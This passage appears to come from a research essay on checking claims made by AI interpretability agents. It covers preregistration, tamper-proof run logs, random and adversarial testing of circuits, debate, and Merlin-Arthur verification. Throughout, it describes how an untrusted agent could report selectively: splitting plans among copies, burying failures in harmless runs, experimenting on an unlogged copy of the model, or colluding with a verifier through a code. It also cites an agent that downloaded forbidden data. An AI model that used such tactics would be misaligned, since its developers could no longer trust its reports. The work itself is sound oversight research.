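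An agent can also get around the safeguard by registering many plans and reporting only the one that succeeds. At a 5% threshold, 14 independent tests of false claims give a better than even chance that at least one passes. The verifier therefore needs a count of every plan for the same question and target model, and can divide the significance threshold by that count. With 14 plans, the threshold would fall from 5% to about 0.36%. The registry should not allow withdrawals, and the count should include plans from copies of the agent, which could otherwise divide the plans among themselves.

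A verifier also needs a rule for plans that have no reported results. At the parapsychology registry, 15 of the 53 confirmatory studies had no posted results when Wiseman and Watt examined them. Under Kasy and Spiess's rule, a verifier would assume that an agent's missing results were unfavorable.

An agent can also register a test that its claim cannot fail. The claim "Ablating this head changes the model's responses to some harmful requests" would be true of almost any head. Vague terms have the same effect. Brodeur and colleagues contrast a plan to measure "health outcomes" with one to measure "incidence of cardiac arrest", because a researcher with the first plan can decide later which outcomes count.

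Rubin calls a test severe if it would probably not confirm a false hypothesis. A plan should therefore state a result that would count against the claim, as the example does with 150 or fewer successes. The verifier can check whether a head could realistically fail the test by running it on several randomly chosen heads. If most pass, a pass is little evidence that the agent's head is special.

### Exploring first and confirming on fresh prompts

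Strict preregistration would rule out much of what makes an interpretability agent useful. The agent that Haklay and colleagues built revised its hypotheses after each round of results. An agent confined to its first plan would have to keep testing its first hypothesis, and it might ignore an unexpected pattern because it was not in the plan.

A study can recover some of this freedom by working in two phases. In the first, the agent runs any analyses it chooses and labels the findings as exploratory. It then registers one or a few claims and tests them on prompts it has not seen.

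In the 200-prompt example, an honest agent might notice during exploration that most of its 60 successes were on requests about weapons. It could then register the narrower claim that ablating the head removes the refusal on more than 80% of weapons requests and fewer than 20% of others. The verifier would draw 200 new prompts of each kind. If the claim passed, the developer would learn something true about the head that a plan written at the start would probably not have tested.

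Retesting on fresh prompts also removes most findings that arose by chance. Suppose a scan of GPT-2 Small's heads at the 5% level gives about seven false positives, and an agent retests them at the same level. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes again is about 30%. Dividing the retest threshold by seven lowers that chance to about 5%.

Vaccaro allows a plan to change along the way if the researcher writes the rule for the change beforehand. For example, a plan might say that the agent will use longer prompts if the model gets fewer than 20% of the pilot questions right. Following up any other surprise in the confirmatory phase requires another plan and another set of prompts, which takes time and computing power.

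The agent still decides which of its exploratory findings to register. If it finds two circuits that both pass and registers only the one that suits it, testing on fresh prompts won't reveal the other.

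## Reporting every experiment, including failures

A developer could expose the unregistered circuit by requiring the agent to report every experiment it ran, including failures. How well this works depends on who keeps the record.

### A promise, the agent's own log, and a log it cannot change

The simplest version is to instruct the agent to report negative results. This helps if the agent leaves out failures because it assumes nobody wants them. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FARS*, describe a system of agents that writes machine learning papers and can turn a clear negative result into a paper. They kept all 166 papers from its first public run for inspection, including the weak ones. But they warn that an agent might add experiments, change its criteria for success or declare success on incomplete results. Such behavior is hard to detect afterwards if the same agent runs the experiments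 and reports on them.

In the 200-prompt example, the agent could report 20 successes and five failures and state that it had left nothing out. An honest agent that had run only 25 prompts might send the same report.

In the second version, the agent also hands over its own log. The research agent in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) keeps records of its plans, its claims with their evidence, and every call to an outside model. It stores these records in its own directory and may add to them but not edit them. A verifier can compare such a log with the report, but an untrusted agent could leave runs out of both.

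In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) tested a program that traced each reported number through the report, the results file and the run log. It flagged all 49 cases in which the three disagreed, but none of the 25 in which all three contained the same wrong result. An AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25, and had a sound reason for 21. But if an agent deleted 180 true runs from its log, the remaining files would agree and contain no false number for either check to find.

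In the third version, software outside the agent's control records every run. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes a test framework that logs each model call, tool call and file change and hides the logging software from the agent. *LoopTitan* (2026), a study of language model design in which AI agents did much of the work, creates a record for each run before queueing it for a processor, so a run that crashes still leaves an entry. The study's public record covers 482 runs over 36 days, including 31 that failed or were stopped.

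Only this third version gives the verifier a reliable count of experiments. If every experiment has to pass through the logging software, the log can prove that the agent ran no others, which the agent can't prove on its own.

For interpretability experiments, the software should log every run of the target model, with the prompt, the intervention and the output. If it logged only scripts, an agent could put 200 prompts into one script and the log would show a single run.

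The developer may also want a flattering result, so the log should be hard for anyone to alter. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) proposes that neither an agent nor its operator should be able to deny or change a logged action without a verifier noticing. One way to do this is with a hash chain. Each entry includes a short code calculated from the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. Someone who held the whole chain could change an entry and recalculate the later codes, so the verifier should receive the latest code at regular intervals while the agent works.

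### How much logs help an auditor

In the 2025 version of their study of AI scientist systems, Luo and colleagues measured how well an AI auditor detects flawed research with and without access to logs. For each of four flaws, they collected 200 projects, half of which had the flaw. Some flaws rarely or never occurred naturally, so the researchers inserted them by hand. To create data leakage, for example, they changed the code so that the training data included the test data, and edited the logs to match.

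The auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, looked for one flaw at a time and answered yes or no. It saw either the paper alone or the paper with its logs and code, along with instructions on what to look for. Each cell in the table gives the figure for the paper alone, then the figure with logs and code.

| Flaw | Correct answers | Flawed projects caught | False alarms on clean projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing unsuitable or easy benchmarks | 57.5% → 72.5% | 67% → 87% | 52% → 42% |
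| Letting test data into training | 45.5% → 80.0% | 47% → 83% | 56% → 22% |
| Misusing metrics | 49.0% → 73.5% | 42% → 76% | 44% → 29% |
| Reporting only the best test results | 53.5% → 70.0% | 32% → 67% | 25% → 27% |
| All four | 51.4% → 74.0% | 47% → 78% | 44% → 30% |

With only the paper, the auditor did about as well as chance. Access to logs and code raised its accuracy for every flaw, but it was still least accurate on selective reporting. It caught twice as many cases of selective reporting as it had with the paper alone, but missed a third and wrongly flagged about a quarter of clean projects. If one report in ten were selective, an auditor with these error rates would flag about 31 of every 100 reports, and about seven of those flags would be correct. A flag is therefore a reason to examine a report more closely, but not enough to reject it.

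Luo and colleagues published a revised version in October 2026 that covered a fifth flaw, replacing or altering a dataset without disclosing it. The auditor's accuracy rose from 53.7% with the paper alone to 81.5% with logs and code. They caution that the auditor's rules were written for these particular flaws, and that it may miss misconduct that leaves no trace in the logs.

Nobody else appears to have repeated this experiment with the same design. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest later test, using a research agent that saves a structured record of every action. Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from the agent's report on classifying variable stars and falsified 25 to make the results look better. They then asked an auditor running on GPT-5.6-Sol to find the false ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of false claims it caught with the share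 of its flags that were right, was 0.965 with the record and 0.268 with the report alone, where 1 is perfect.

Queen and colleagues also gave eight people an hour to find errors inserted in a paper by the agent. The four who could question an AI auditor connected to the full record found 3.5 errors on average, compared with 0.25 for the four who had only the paper and code.

Most of these errors were false statements that the record contradicted. A selective report contradicts nothing in the log, so an auditor has to notice that something is missing, which is probably harder. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of the field, describes a similar difference. Automated verifiers with execution logs caught nearly all the execution failures researchers had inserted, but fewer mismatches between papers and their code.

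Reviewers can also use logs to clear an agent of suspicion. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports a review of all the raw model calls and code from two projects, which found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments.

### Drug trials in regulators' files and in journals

Drug regulators have tried something close to an outside log. A company that wants the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a drug must register its trials with the agency in advance and report all the results. The FDA therefore knows about failed trials that never appear in a journal.

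de Vries, Roest and colleagues (2018), in *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, compared the FDA's files on 105 antidepressant trials with the published articles. The FDA considered 53 trials positive and 52 negative or questionable. Journals published 52 of the positive trials but only 25 of the others. Ten of those 25 looked positive in print, because the articles left out unfavorable outcomes or swapped the main outcome with a secondary one. So 62 of the 77 published trials (81%) appeared positive, when the true share was about half. Only four of the 77 stated plainly that the drug had not beaten a placebo.

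Medical journals began to require advance registration in 2005, and a 2007 law required it for most drug trials. Some negative trials that ended before 2004 remained unpublished, but journals published all 25 trials that ended in 2004 or later, including nine negative ones.

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) compares older and newer drugs using a largely overlapping set of trials. Effects are in standard deviations.

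| | Drugs approved 1987–2002 | Drugs approved 2008–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 74 | 30 |
| Negative trials that journals reported accurately | 4 of 37 (11%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Average effect in the FDA's files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Average effect in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

Journals exaggerated the effect of the newer drugs half as much as that of the older ones, and not at all when Turner and colleagues counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. Registration probably contributed to this improvement, but lawsuits and publicity about hidden trials also put pressure on companies in those years. The US government enforced the 2007 law weakly. Turner and colleagues report that it had left more than $5 billion in fines uncollected.

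A drug trial is also much harder to run in secret than an ablation, which may take seconds. A developer can't rely on an agent to register every ablation, so the logging has to be automatic.

### What a complete log still misses

A log has no entries for experiments that the agent never ran. If an agent avoids testing the attention head it is studying on requests about fraud, even its complete record will be slanted, though a verifier who thinks to look for such requests in the log can at least see that they are missing.

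An agent might also reason that a certain test would probably fail, or remember a published result, and choose a different test without running the first. A log of its written reasoning might not reveal this. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, points out that an agent may record a cleaned-up rationale while acting on something else.

The same survey notes that steps taken outside the monitored software are not logged. An agent with access to another copy of the target model could search there, then repeat only the successful experiments on the logged copy. The log would be short and would include every experiment run on that copy, but it would mislead a verifier by omitting the earlier failures. A verifier might be suspicious if the first recorded experiment succeeded, but luck or good prior knowledge could produce the same log.

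A log that covers downloads can sometimes expose preparation of this kind. DiscoveryAgent once downloaded test data that Queen and colleagues had told it to avoid. Their AI auditor found the download in the record and identified the round when it happened. The researchers restored the agent to its state at the end of the fifth round, blocked the relevant web addresses and reran the later rounds. But an agent that already had a copy of the target model on another computer would not need to download one.

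### Hiding a result in a long record

An agent that can't delete its failures can hide them among other results. Suppose the agent in the 200-prompt example runs another 9,800 harmless experiments, so that the 140 failures make up 1.4% of the log. A verifier who reads 50 entries at random has about an even chance of seeing no failures. With the original 200 entries, the same verifier would expect to see 35 failures. Assuming the worst about missing results doesn't help, because the agent has reported every result.

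Something similar happened with two failed trials of the antidepressant desvenlafaxine. According to Turner and colleagues, a journal article pooled the two trials and handled dropouts differently from the original analysis, which made the combined result significant. The article did report that neither trial was significant on its own, but it left this out of the abstract and first mentioned it on the fifth page of the results section.

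AI auditors can read far more than people can, but they also miss scattered evidence. Queen and colleagues inserted false claims into the reports of two other research systems, whose records were less organized. They changed one data coverage figure from 44.3% to 58.7%, and only three of six audits caught it, because the relevant summary pointed to another file for the true value. In another case, they removed a warning that the agent had used the same data both to choose its model and to evaluate it. All three audits missed this omission, which is close to selective presentation. The evidence was in the record but spread over several experiments. Neither system had tried to hide anything, and an agent that did try could presumably scatter the evidence more widely.

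In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), the research log grew too long for the agent itself to use effectively, so the agent began to write a regular summary to read alongside it. A summary like this would also give a verifier less to read, but a verifier who read only the summary would again see only what the agent had selected.

### A report format that uses the log

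A short report can avoid this if software takes its main figures directly from the log. Here is how it might look for the 200-prompt example, with some invented details added:

| Part of the report | Example | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Count of all runs bearing on the claim | 212 prompts with this head ablated; no other heads tested | Software, from the log |
| Distribution of effects | Refusal disappeared on 60 prompts and remained on 140; 45 of the 60 were among the 60 weapons requests | Software, from the log |
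| Strongest result against the claim | On the 140 requests about other topics, refusal remained on 125 | The agent proposes one, and the verifier can replace it |
| Reason for each exclusion | 12 prompts gave no output because the processor ran out of memory | The agent, with the error messages attached |

The verifier has to decide which runs bear on the claim, because an agent could dismiss its failures as irrelevant. A reasonable rule would include every run that altered the named head and measured refusal, as well as searches through other components. If the agent scanned 144 heads before naming this one, the verifier needs to know that to correct for the number of tests. If the claim is about a circuit, the report should list every rival circuit that passed.

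If the report reserves space for the contrary result, the agent can't use that space for another success. In Cao and Sun's model, two opposed advocates with equal space mislead a reader if they can fill all of it with their favorite results. The reader reaches the right average if each result has its own fixed space, which stays empty when an advocate withholds that result. An agent reporting alone has no opponent, so the software has to fill any space the agent leaves empty.

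Each number should also link to the run that produced it. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) argues that logs are necessary but not sufficient, and that a system should also record which evidence supports each claim. Such links would expose the real but misplaced numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found in papers by AI agents. But most of the claims their automated checker could not confirm were traceable, so a failed check is a reason to ask the agent for the source rather than to conclude that the claim is false.

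Exclusions need a rule that doesn't depend on the result. *LoopTitan* allows a run to be repeated only after an infrastructure failure, not because the result looks wrong. The verifier can also check how much the exclusions matter by counting all 12 missing prompts first as failures and then as successes. The head's success rate would be between 28% and 34%, which is too low to support the general claim. If the agent had instead excluded its 140 failures, the same calculation on the 200 prompts would give a range of 30% to 100%, showing the verifier that the claim depended on the exclusions.

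## Testing the claim on cases the agent did not choose

A log of the agent's experiments has no results for prompts the agent avoided, so the verifier can run some of those prompts to test the claim. A handful is enough to expose a badly wrong claim, but finding failures that occur only in rare situations takes thousands of prompts or a deliberate search.

### The procedure

The test has five steps:

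1. The agent states its claim and the population of cases it covers. In the 200-prompt example, the claim is that ablating the head removes the refusal, and the population is all harmful requests that the target model normally refuses.
2. The verifier freezes the claim by storing a copy that the agent can't edit, including the ablation method and the metric.
3. The verifier draws cases at random, using random numbers that the agent could not foresee.
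4. Someone uses the agent's explanation to predict the result for each case.
5. The verifier runs the experiments with its own code and compares the results with the predictions.

Unlike preregistration, this test can begin after the agent has finished its work.

The random numbers could come from a public lottery held after step 2. If the verifier computed them from the text of the claim, an agent could reword the claim until it got a favorable draw.

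When an agent freezes a claim about a circuit, it has to specify whether the claim concerns the circuit's exact connections or its function. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched five Pythia models for the circuit that copies a token from earlier in the text, repeating the search with common and rare tokens. The 75 circuits they found contained different connections but did the same job. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most of the token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. An agent that claimed to have found "the copying circuit" could therefore mean a particular set of connections, which another search might not reproduce, or the function they perform, which another search probably would.

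The claim also has to specify which parts of the model the test leaves intact. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components, instead of only the selected connections, raised a circuit's measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

A frozen metric can turn out to be poor. In *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a study of how models explain themselves, one registered metric was so coarse that almost every result was exactly zero. The researchers reported the flaw and drew their conclusions from another metric, but did not relabel the second metric as primary. A verifier could let an agent do the same if the report includes both metrics.

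### Five random prompts

In the 200-prompt example, the refusal remains on 70% of prompts. If the verifier draws five prompts at random from a population with the same rate, the chance that the refusal disappears on all five is 0.3^5, or about 0.2%. The verifier therefore has about a 99.8% chance of finding at least one prompt where the refusal remains. The 20 prompts the agent chose included no such case.

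The same check would probably have caught the mislabeled "previous-token head" in Pythia-160M. Haklay and colleagues found that the label held 42% of the time. At that rate, five random texts would include at least one exception 98.7% of the time.

One failure refutes a claim that the head always matters, but not a claim that it usually does. Tested on five random prompts, a head that works on 95% of prompts would fail at least once about 23% of the time. To test a claim about a rate, the verifier needs more prompts and a pass mark. With 20 random prompts and a pass mark of 15 successes, a head that works on 95% of prompts would fail the test about once in 3,000 attempts, and a head that works on 30% would pass about once in 23,000 attempts.

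### Predicting each result before the experiment

A success rate doesn't test whether the agent understands when the head matters. Suppose the rates from the invented log hold in the new sample, so that ablation removes the refusal on 45 of 60 weapons requests and 15 of 140 others. The explanation "this head controls refusal" predicts that ablation always removes the refusal, which is right on 30% of prompts. The explanation "this head controls refusal of weapons requests" is right on 170 of 200, or 85%. But always predicting that the refusal will remain would be right on 70% without any explanation, so the weapons explanation adds only 15 percentage points.

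If the agent makes the predictions itself, it may rely on something it left out of its explanation, such as unlogged runs or a published result it remembers. The verifier can avoid this by having a separate forecaster make the predictions from the written explanation. *Predictive Credit* (2026) tests this way of scoring explanations. In one experiment, a language model forecast the effect of the same change on 40 small learning tasks. Its average error was 6.4 percentage points with only a description of the task, 3.8 with a note that gave the true mechanism, and 8.2 with a note that gave a false one. This was an easy case, because researchers wrote the notes and included strong hints about the direction of the effect.

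The verifier should also choose the experiments. HyVE, the agent that Khan and colleagues built, designs its own tests. Human raters scored how well its plans tested its hypotheses on a scale from 0 to 2, and the average ranged from 0.71 to 1.71 depending on the underlying model. One hypothesis was that an MLP block detects spam by combining information from earlier tokens, but the plan did not test whether the block combines anything.

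The verifier can randomly sample interventions as well as prompts. GPT-2 Small has 10,296 pairs of attention heads, and a good explanation should predict the effect of ablating a pair the agent never tried. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) applies a similar standard to networks that model themselves, judging them on interventions they have not yet run.

Random interventions could help catch an agent that finds two circuits and reports only one, because its explanation would wrongly imply that the heads in the second circuit don't matter. Backup heads could still hide the effect of ablating those heads if the verifier ablated too few at once.

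If the verifier can guess the rival explanation, it can choose cases where that explanation and the agent's make different predictions. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from machine translation, where a model might represent gender directly or use a person's profession as a stand-in. Both explanations hold up when tested again on the usual data, and only unusual inputs, where their predictions differ, can distinguish them.

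### How many draws a rare failure takes

If a claim fails on a fraction f of cases, the chance that n random draws include at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)^n

For a claim that fails on 0.1% of cases, 59 draws find a failure only about 6% of the time. The number of draws needed for a 95% chance is roughly 3/f:

| Share of cases on which the claim fails | Draws for a 95% chance of finding a failure |
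|---|---|
| 70% | 3 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Rare failures can matter. If a model receives a million harmful requests a day, a safeguard that fails on 0.1% of them fails a thousand times a day. An agent can also make a claim that is nearly always true, knowing where it fails and expecting a small random sample to miss those cases.

### Searching for the worst case

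The verifier can instead search for failures deliberately. It scores many cases by how far the result differs from what the agent's explanation predicts, looks for a pattern in the worst ones, and tests more cases that fit it.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, did a simple version of this for three published circuits. One completes the Mary sentence. Another predicts the next parameter name in the documentation of a Python function. The third completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year.

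For each prompt, they ran the full model, then ran the circuit with everything outside it overwritten by values from a second prompt. They compared the two sets of next-word probabilities using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another:

KL divergence = sum over all words of [model's probability × ln(model's probability ÷ circuit's probability)]

The measure is 0 if the circuit matches the model exactly, and it grows as the circuit gives less probability to the words the model favors. For each task, the evaluation used all one million pairings of 1,000 prompts with 1,000 replacement prompts.

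In the circuits' original tests, the two prompts in a pair had more in common. With the Mary sentence, for example, both prompts mentioned the same place and object. Pairing prompts freely could make the circuits look worse than they are, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso repeated the test with a million pairs matched in the original way.

| Task | Average, any pair | Worst, any pair | Average, matched pairs | Worst, matched pairs |
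|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary sentence | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

Matching the pairs cut the average for the Mary sentence by almost 90%, so the objection was largely right about typical performance. But the worst of the matched pairs was still more than 15 standard deviations above the average. In each of the ten worst matched pairs listed, the model correctly named the recipient, while the circuit repeated the giver's name.

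The Mary circuit did especially badly when the object being given was romantic, although the published explanation of the circuit gives the object no role. Kisses and necklaces appeared in six of the ten worst unmatched pairs. This alone is weak evidence, because four of the six used the same sentence about Erica and Justin, but the pattern also appeared when uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso grouped the million pairs by object. They suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in ordinary contexts and become active when the object is romantic.

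Even in its ten worst unmatched pairs, the later-year circuit gave the same most likely answer as the model. Those cases were predictable because the correct probabilities for the two prompts are very different. A year ending in 94 leaves only a few valid answers, while a replacement ending in 01 allows nearly all of them.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also prove how many independent draws a verifier needs to put a ceiling on most of the distribution. Let p be the percentile of interest, written as a fraction, and ε a safety margin. The verifier sorts the n draws from smallest to largest and takes the one in position k, where k is (p + ε) × n rounded up. The ceiling is too low only if at least k draws fall below the true percentile. It is therefore high enough with probability

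P(Binomial(n, p) ≤ k − 1)

Two rows of their table show how the requirement grows. The last column follows from the formula.

| Percentile | Confidence | Margin ε | Draws needed | Draw that serves as the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 95% | 0.04 | 59 | The largest |
| 99th | 95% | 0.005 | 1,049 | The sixth largest |

If the ceiling is the highest value in 59 random draws, it is too low only if every draw falls below the 95th percentile, which has a probability of 0.95^59, or about 5%. This does not limit how bad the remaining 5% of cases can be, so a verifier who cares about those cases still has to search for them.

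The draws must also be independent, and the million unmatched pairs are not, because each prompt appears in a thousand of them. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest counting the pairs as only 1,000 draws, though this understates the evidence.

### Newer tests of circuits

Circuits can fail on a whole category of cases and still look accurate overall. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) checked separately whether circuits reproduce a model's right and wrong answers. GPT-2 Small ranked the wrong name above the right one on only 884 of 100,000 versions of the Mary sentence. The published circuit chose the same name as the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Because errors are so rare, the circuit matches the model on nearly 99% of all prompts and would probably pass a random spot check.

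A model's wrong answers tend to win by a small margin, so a small change can flip them. On several tests with multiple-choice science questions, the gap shrank when Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers that had won by the same margin. On the Mary sentence, the gap persisted for every circuit they tested.

They also found why the circuit missed some of the errors. Restoring attention heads at certain token positions raised the share of errors it reproduced from 14% to 75% on new prompts, and lowered agreement on correct answers by only 0.4 percentage points. The larger circuit reproduced 137 more errors, and in 107 of these, replacing what the restored heads read from the object with the corresponding information for "snack" brought back the correct name. Here the original circuit was right on prompts the model got wrong, the reverse of what the 2024 study found. Both results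 suggest that the object affects the choice of name through parts of the model that the published circuit leaves out.

Zhang and colleagues recommend dividing the prompts into fixed groups before testing any circuit and reporting each group separately. A verifier testing the refusal claim could draw 100 requests from each of ten topics instead of 1,000 from the whole population. That would give a rare topic as many tests as a common one.

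Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace sampling with proof. They join a circuit and the full network into one network with a shared input. Verification software then tries to prove that the two outputs stay within a set tolerance of each other for every input in a region, such as all slightly altered versions of an image. Among circuits found in the usual way, by testing sample inputs, only 9.5% to 46.5% stayed within the tolerance throughout the region, depending on the dataset. When the search required a proof at each step, every circuit stayed within the tolerance, and the circuits were only slightly larger.

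The proofs took 3 to 50 minutes per circuit on average, compared with less than a second for the usual method, and covered only small vision models. Verification software can't yet handle the largest models. A proof about small changes to an image also gives no information about a different image.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee that applies more directly to an agent that chooses its examples. They delete examples at random, search for the circuit again, and repeat this 1,000 times. They keep only the components that the search selects consistently. If d is the probability of deleting each example and τ is the share of searches that must agree, the selection provably stays the same after up to r additions, removals or substitutions of examples, where

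r = ln(1.5 − τ) ÷ ln(d), rounded down

The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence. With the default image settings (d = 0.6 and τ = 0.95), it covers a single change. With larger example sets and other settings, it covered up to 59 changes. On GPT-2 Small, the method matched the accuracy of an ordinary circuit for the Mary sentence while using 58% fewer connections.

If a circuit's r is large enough, an agent could not alter the circuit by swapping one or two examples, but it still could by choosing the entire set. The guarantee also covers only which components the search selects, so the verifier would still have to test the agent's explanation of those components on new prompts.

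### Narrow claims, missing situations and unfair cases

An agent can respond to a failed test by narrowing its claim until the claim passes. It might narrow a claim about all harmful requests to weapons requests, then to requests about homemade weapons. This is sometimes honest, since the narrower claim may be the true one. The verifier should test each new version on fresh cases and count the attempts, as with repeated plans. It should also report how much of the original population the claim still covers. In the example, a claim about weapons requests covers only 30% of the prompts. If the developer sets a minimum coverage beforehand, the agent can't pass by narrowing its claim to a few cases where it holds.

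The population may also omit the situations that matter. The prompts for the Mary sentence in the 2024 study used only eight objects, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that the circuit could do very poorly on others. Drawing more prompts from that population would not test any other objects. The verifier should therefore build the population from the situations in which the developer will rely on the claim. For a claim about refusals, these might include requests in other languages and requests late in a long conversation. The report should state anything the verifier could not test as a limit on the claim.

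Even a well-built population can miss a rare trigger. If the head matters only when a request contains one particular phrase, random draws and searches are unlikely to reveal this unless the verifier tries something close to that phrase. An opposing agent with its own access to the target model might know which requests to try.

A single worst case found by search doesn't refute a claim about typical behavior, such as the agent's claim that the head matters on at least 80% of requests. The verifier should judge such a claim on the random sample and use the search to test claims that allow no exceptions. It should also decide before searching which inputs count, so that gibberish isn't accepted as a counterexample.

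When the search finds a pattern, the verifier can measure how common it is. Kisses and necklaces are two of the eight equally likely objects in the 2024 prompts, so about a quarter of the prompts involve one of them. The verifier could draw new prompts from that quarter and count how often the circuit gives the wrong name. If errors are rare, the claim about typical behavior stands with a noted exception, but if they are common, the claim was wrong about typical behavior too.

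## Giving an opposing agent the right to present evidence

A verifier can test a claim only in the situations it thinks of. A second agent with its own access to the target model could look for others, and the verifier could encourage this by rewarding it for proving the first agent wrong. AI supervision researchers call this *debate*, in which two experts argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. They usually compare it with *consultancy*, in which a single expert, who may be arguing for a wrong answer, advises the judge. An interpretability agent that reports alone to a verifier is in the consultant's position.

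### A debate about handwritten digits

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. They tried it on a game that is also a small, exact model of selective presentation:

1. Two players see a handwritten digit. The judge does not.
2. One player names the correct digit and the other names a wrong one.
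3. The players take turns revealing one pixel each, until the judge has seen four or six. They may reveal only pixels that belong to the digit, not blank ones.
4. The judge, a small neural network, picks whichever of the two digits fits the revealed pixels better.

Neither player can lie about a pixel, just as an agent can't safely lie about a result that the verifier will rerun. A dishonest player can only choose which true pixels to show.

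Irving and colleagues trained the judge on randomly chosen pixels. With six random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When two opponents chose the six pixels, the honest player won on 88.9% of the images. The judge had to choose between only two digits instead of ten, but this was little help, because the liar could try all nine wrong digits and was counted as the winner on an image if any of them succeeded. The players were equally strong, since each planned its moves by simulating 10,000 continuations of the game with full access to the judge.

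Much of the improvement depended on *precommitment*, the rule that the liar must name its digit before revealing any pixels. Without this rule, the liar wins if the judge picks any wrong digit, so it can change its lie during the game.

| | Six pixels | Four pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy on random pixels | 59.4% | 48.2% |
| Honest player's win rate without precommitment | 74.4% | 59.7% |
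| Honest player's win rate with precommitment | 88.9% | 85.2% |

With four pixels, having an opponent added 11.5 percentage points and precommitment added another 25.5. An interpretability agent that makes a vague claim can change its answer during the debate, as a liar who has not precommitted can. If an opponent shows that ablating the head leaves refusals of fraud requests intact, the agent can reply that it meant only requests about weapons. The verifier therefore has to settle exactly what the claim covers before the debate begins.

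The lies that succeeded despite precommitment mostly involved the digits 8 and 9. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is because the players could not reveal blank pixels. Most of the strokes in a 5 also fit an 8, so the honest player needed to show a blank spot where an 8 would have ink. The equivalent of a blank pixel in interpretability is an experiment in which nothing happened, such as each of the 140 failures in the 200-prompt example. An opponent that could present only positive findings could not use those failures as evidence.

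The game also works only if the judge can trust each pixel. Irving and colleagues point out that two players can't usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody reveals the coin. A verifier who can't rerun the opponent's experiments would have to trust the opponent's account of them.

### A hostile selector and a judge who may answer "don't know"

The judge in the pixel game always had to pick a digit, even if the pixels didn't show which one was right. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma et al., 2024) lets the judge answer "don't know", and proves what this can guarantee about the evidence. The judge, Arthur, classifies an image after seeing only a small part of it. The part comes either from Merlin, who wants Arthur to get the right answer, or from Morgana, who wants him to get a wrong one. Arthur doesn't know which of them chose it.

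Morgana is necessary because Merlin and Arthur could otherwise develop a code. Suppose they are sorting pictures of boats from pictures of islands, and every picture includes some sea and sky. Merlin could send a patch of sea whenever the picture shows a boat and a patch of sky whenever it shows an island. Arthur would learn the code and classify every picture correctly, even though sea and sky are equally common in both kinds. High accuracy with a friendly selector therefore guarantees nothing about the evidence, because the information can lie entirely in Merlin's choice of patch.

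Morgana breaks the code by sending Arthur a patch of sky from a picture of a boat. Arthur then has to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky, so Merlin can help him only by sending part of the boat or the island.

An AI verifier trained alongside an interpretability agent could learn a similar code. The verifier might then reach the right verdict on every training case even though the experiments it saw proved nothing about the target model. The agent could later use the code to get the verifier to accept a false claim.

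The main theorem takes Merlin's way of selecting as given. It considers the Arthur who does best against the worst possible Morgana:

ε = min over Arthurs of max over Morganas of P(Arthur fails on a random image)

Arthur fails on an image if he doesn't name the right class from Merlin's part, or if he names the wrong class from Morgana's. Answering "don't know" to Morgana is not a failure. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that there is then a set of images D′ such that

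P(a random image is in D′) ≥ 1 − ε

and, within D′, any image that contains the part Merlin selected from another image has the same class as that image. In other words, if Arthur rarely fails, Merlin's evidence is conclusive on nearly all of the data, once the images outside D′ are removed.

The last condition matters, as an example with 14 images shows. There are six different fish and six different fruits:

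| Class | Seven images in each class |
|---|---|
| A | Six images with one fish each, and one image with all six fruits |
| B | Six images with one fruit each, and one image with all six fish |

1. Merlin sends a fish for class A and a fruit for class B, and Arthur answers accordingly.
2. This works on the 12 images with a single item. It fails on the two crowded images, because Merlin has no fish to send from the picture of six fruits and no fruit to send from the picture of six fish. The failure rate ε is 2/14, or 1/7.
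3. Each fish appears in exactly two images, once alone in class A and once with the others in class B. Over the whole dataset, seeing a particular fish therefore leaves the odds at 50%.
4. Without the two crowded images, every fish indicates class A and every fruit indicates class B. These 12 images are D′, and they make up 6/7 of the data.

Arthur succeeds on 86% of the images even though no single piece of evidence is informative about the class. This is possible because the fish are spread over six images in one class and are all in one image in the other, so Morgana can misuse them in only one image. Wäldchen and colleagues measure this imbalance with a number κ, which is 6 here.

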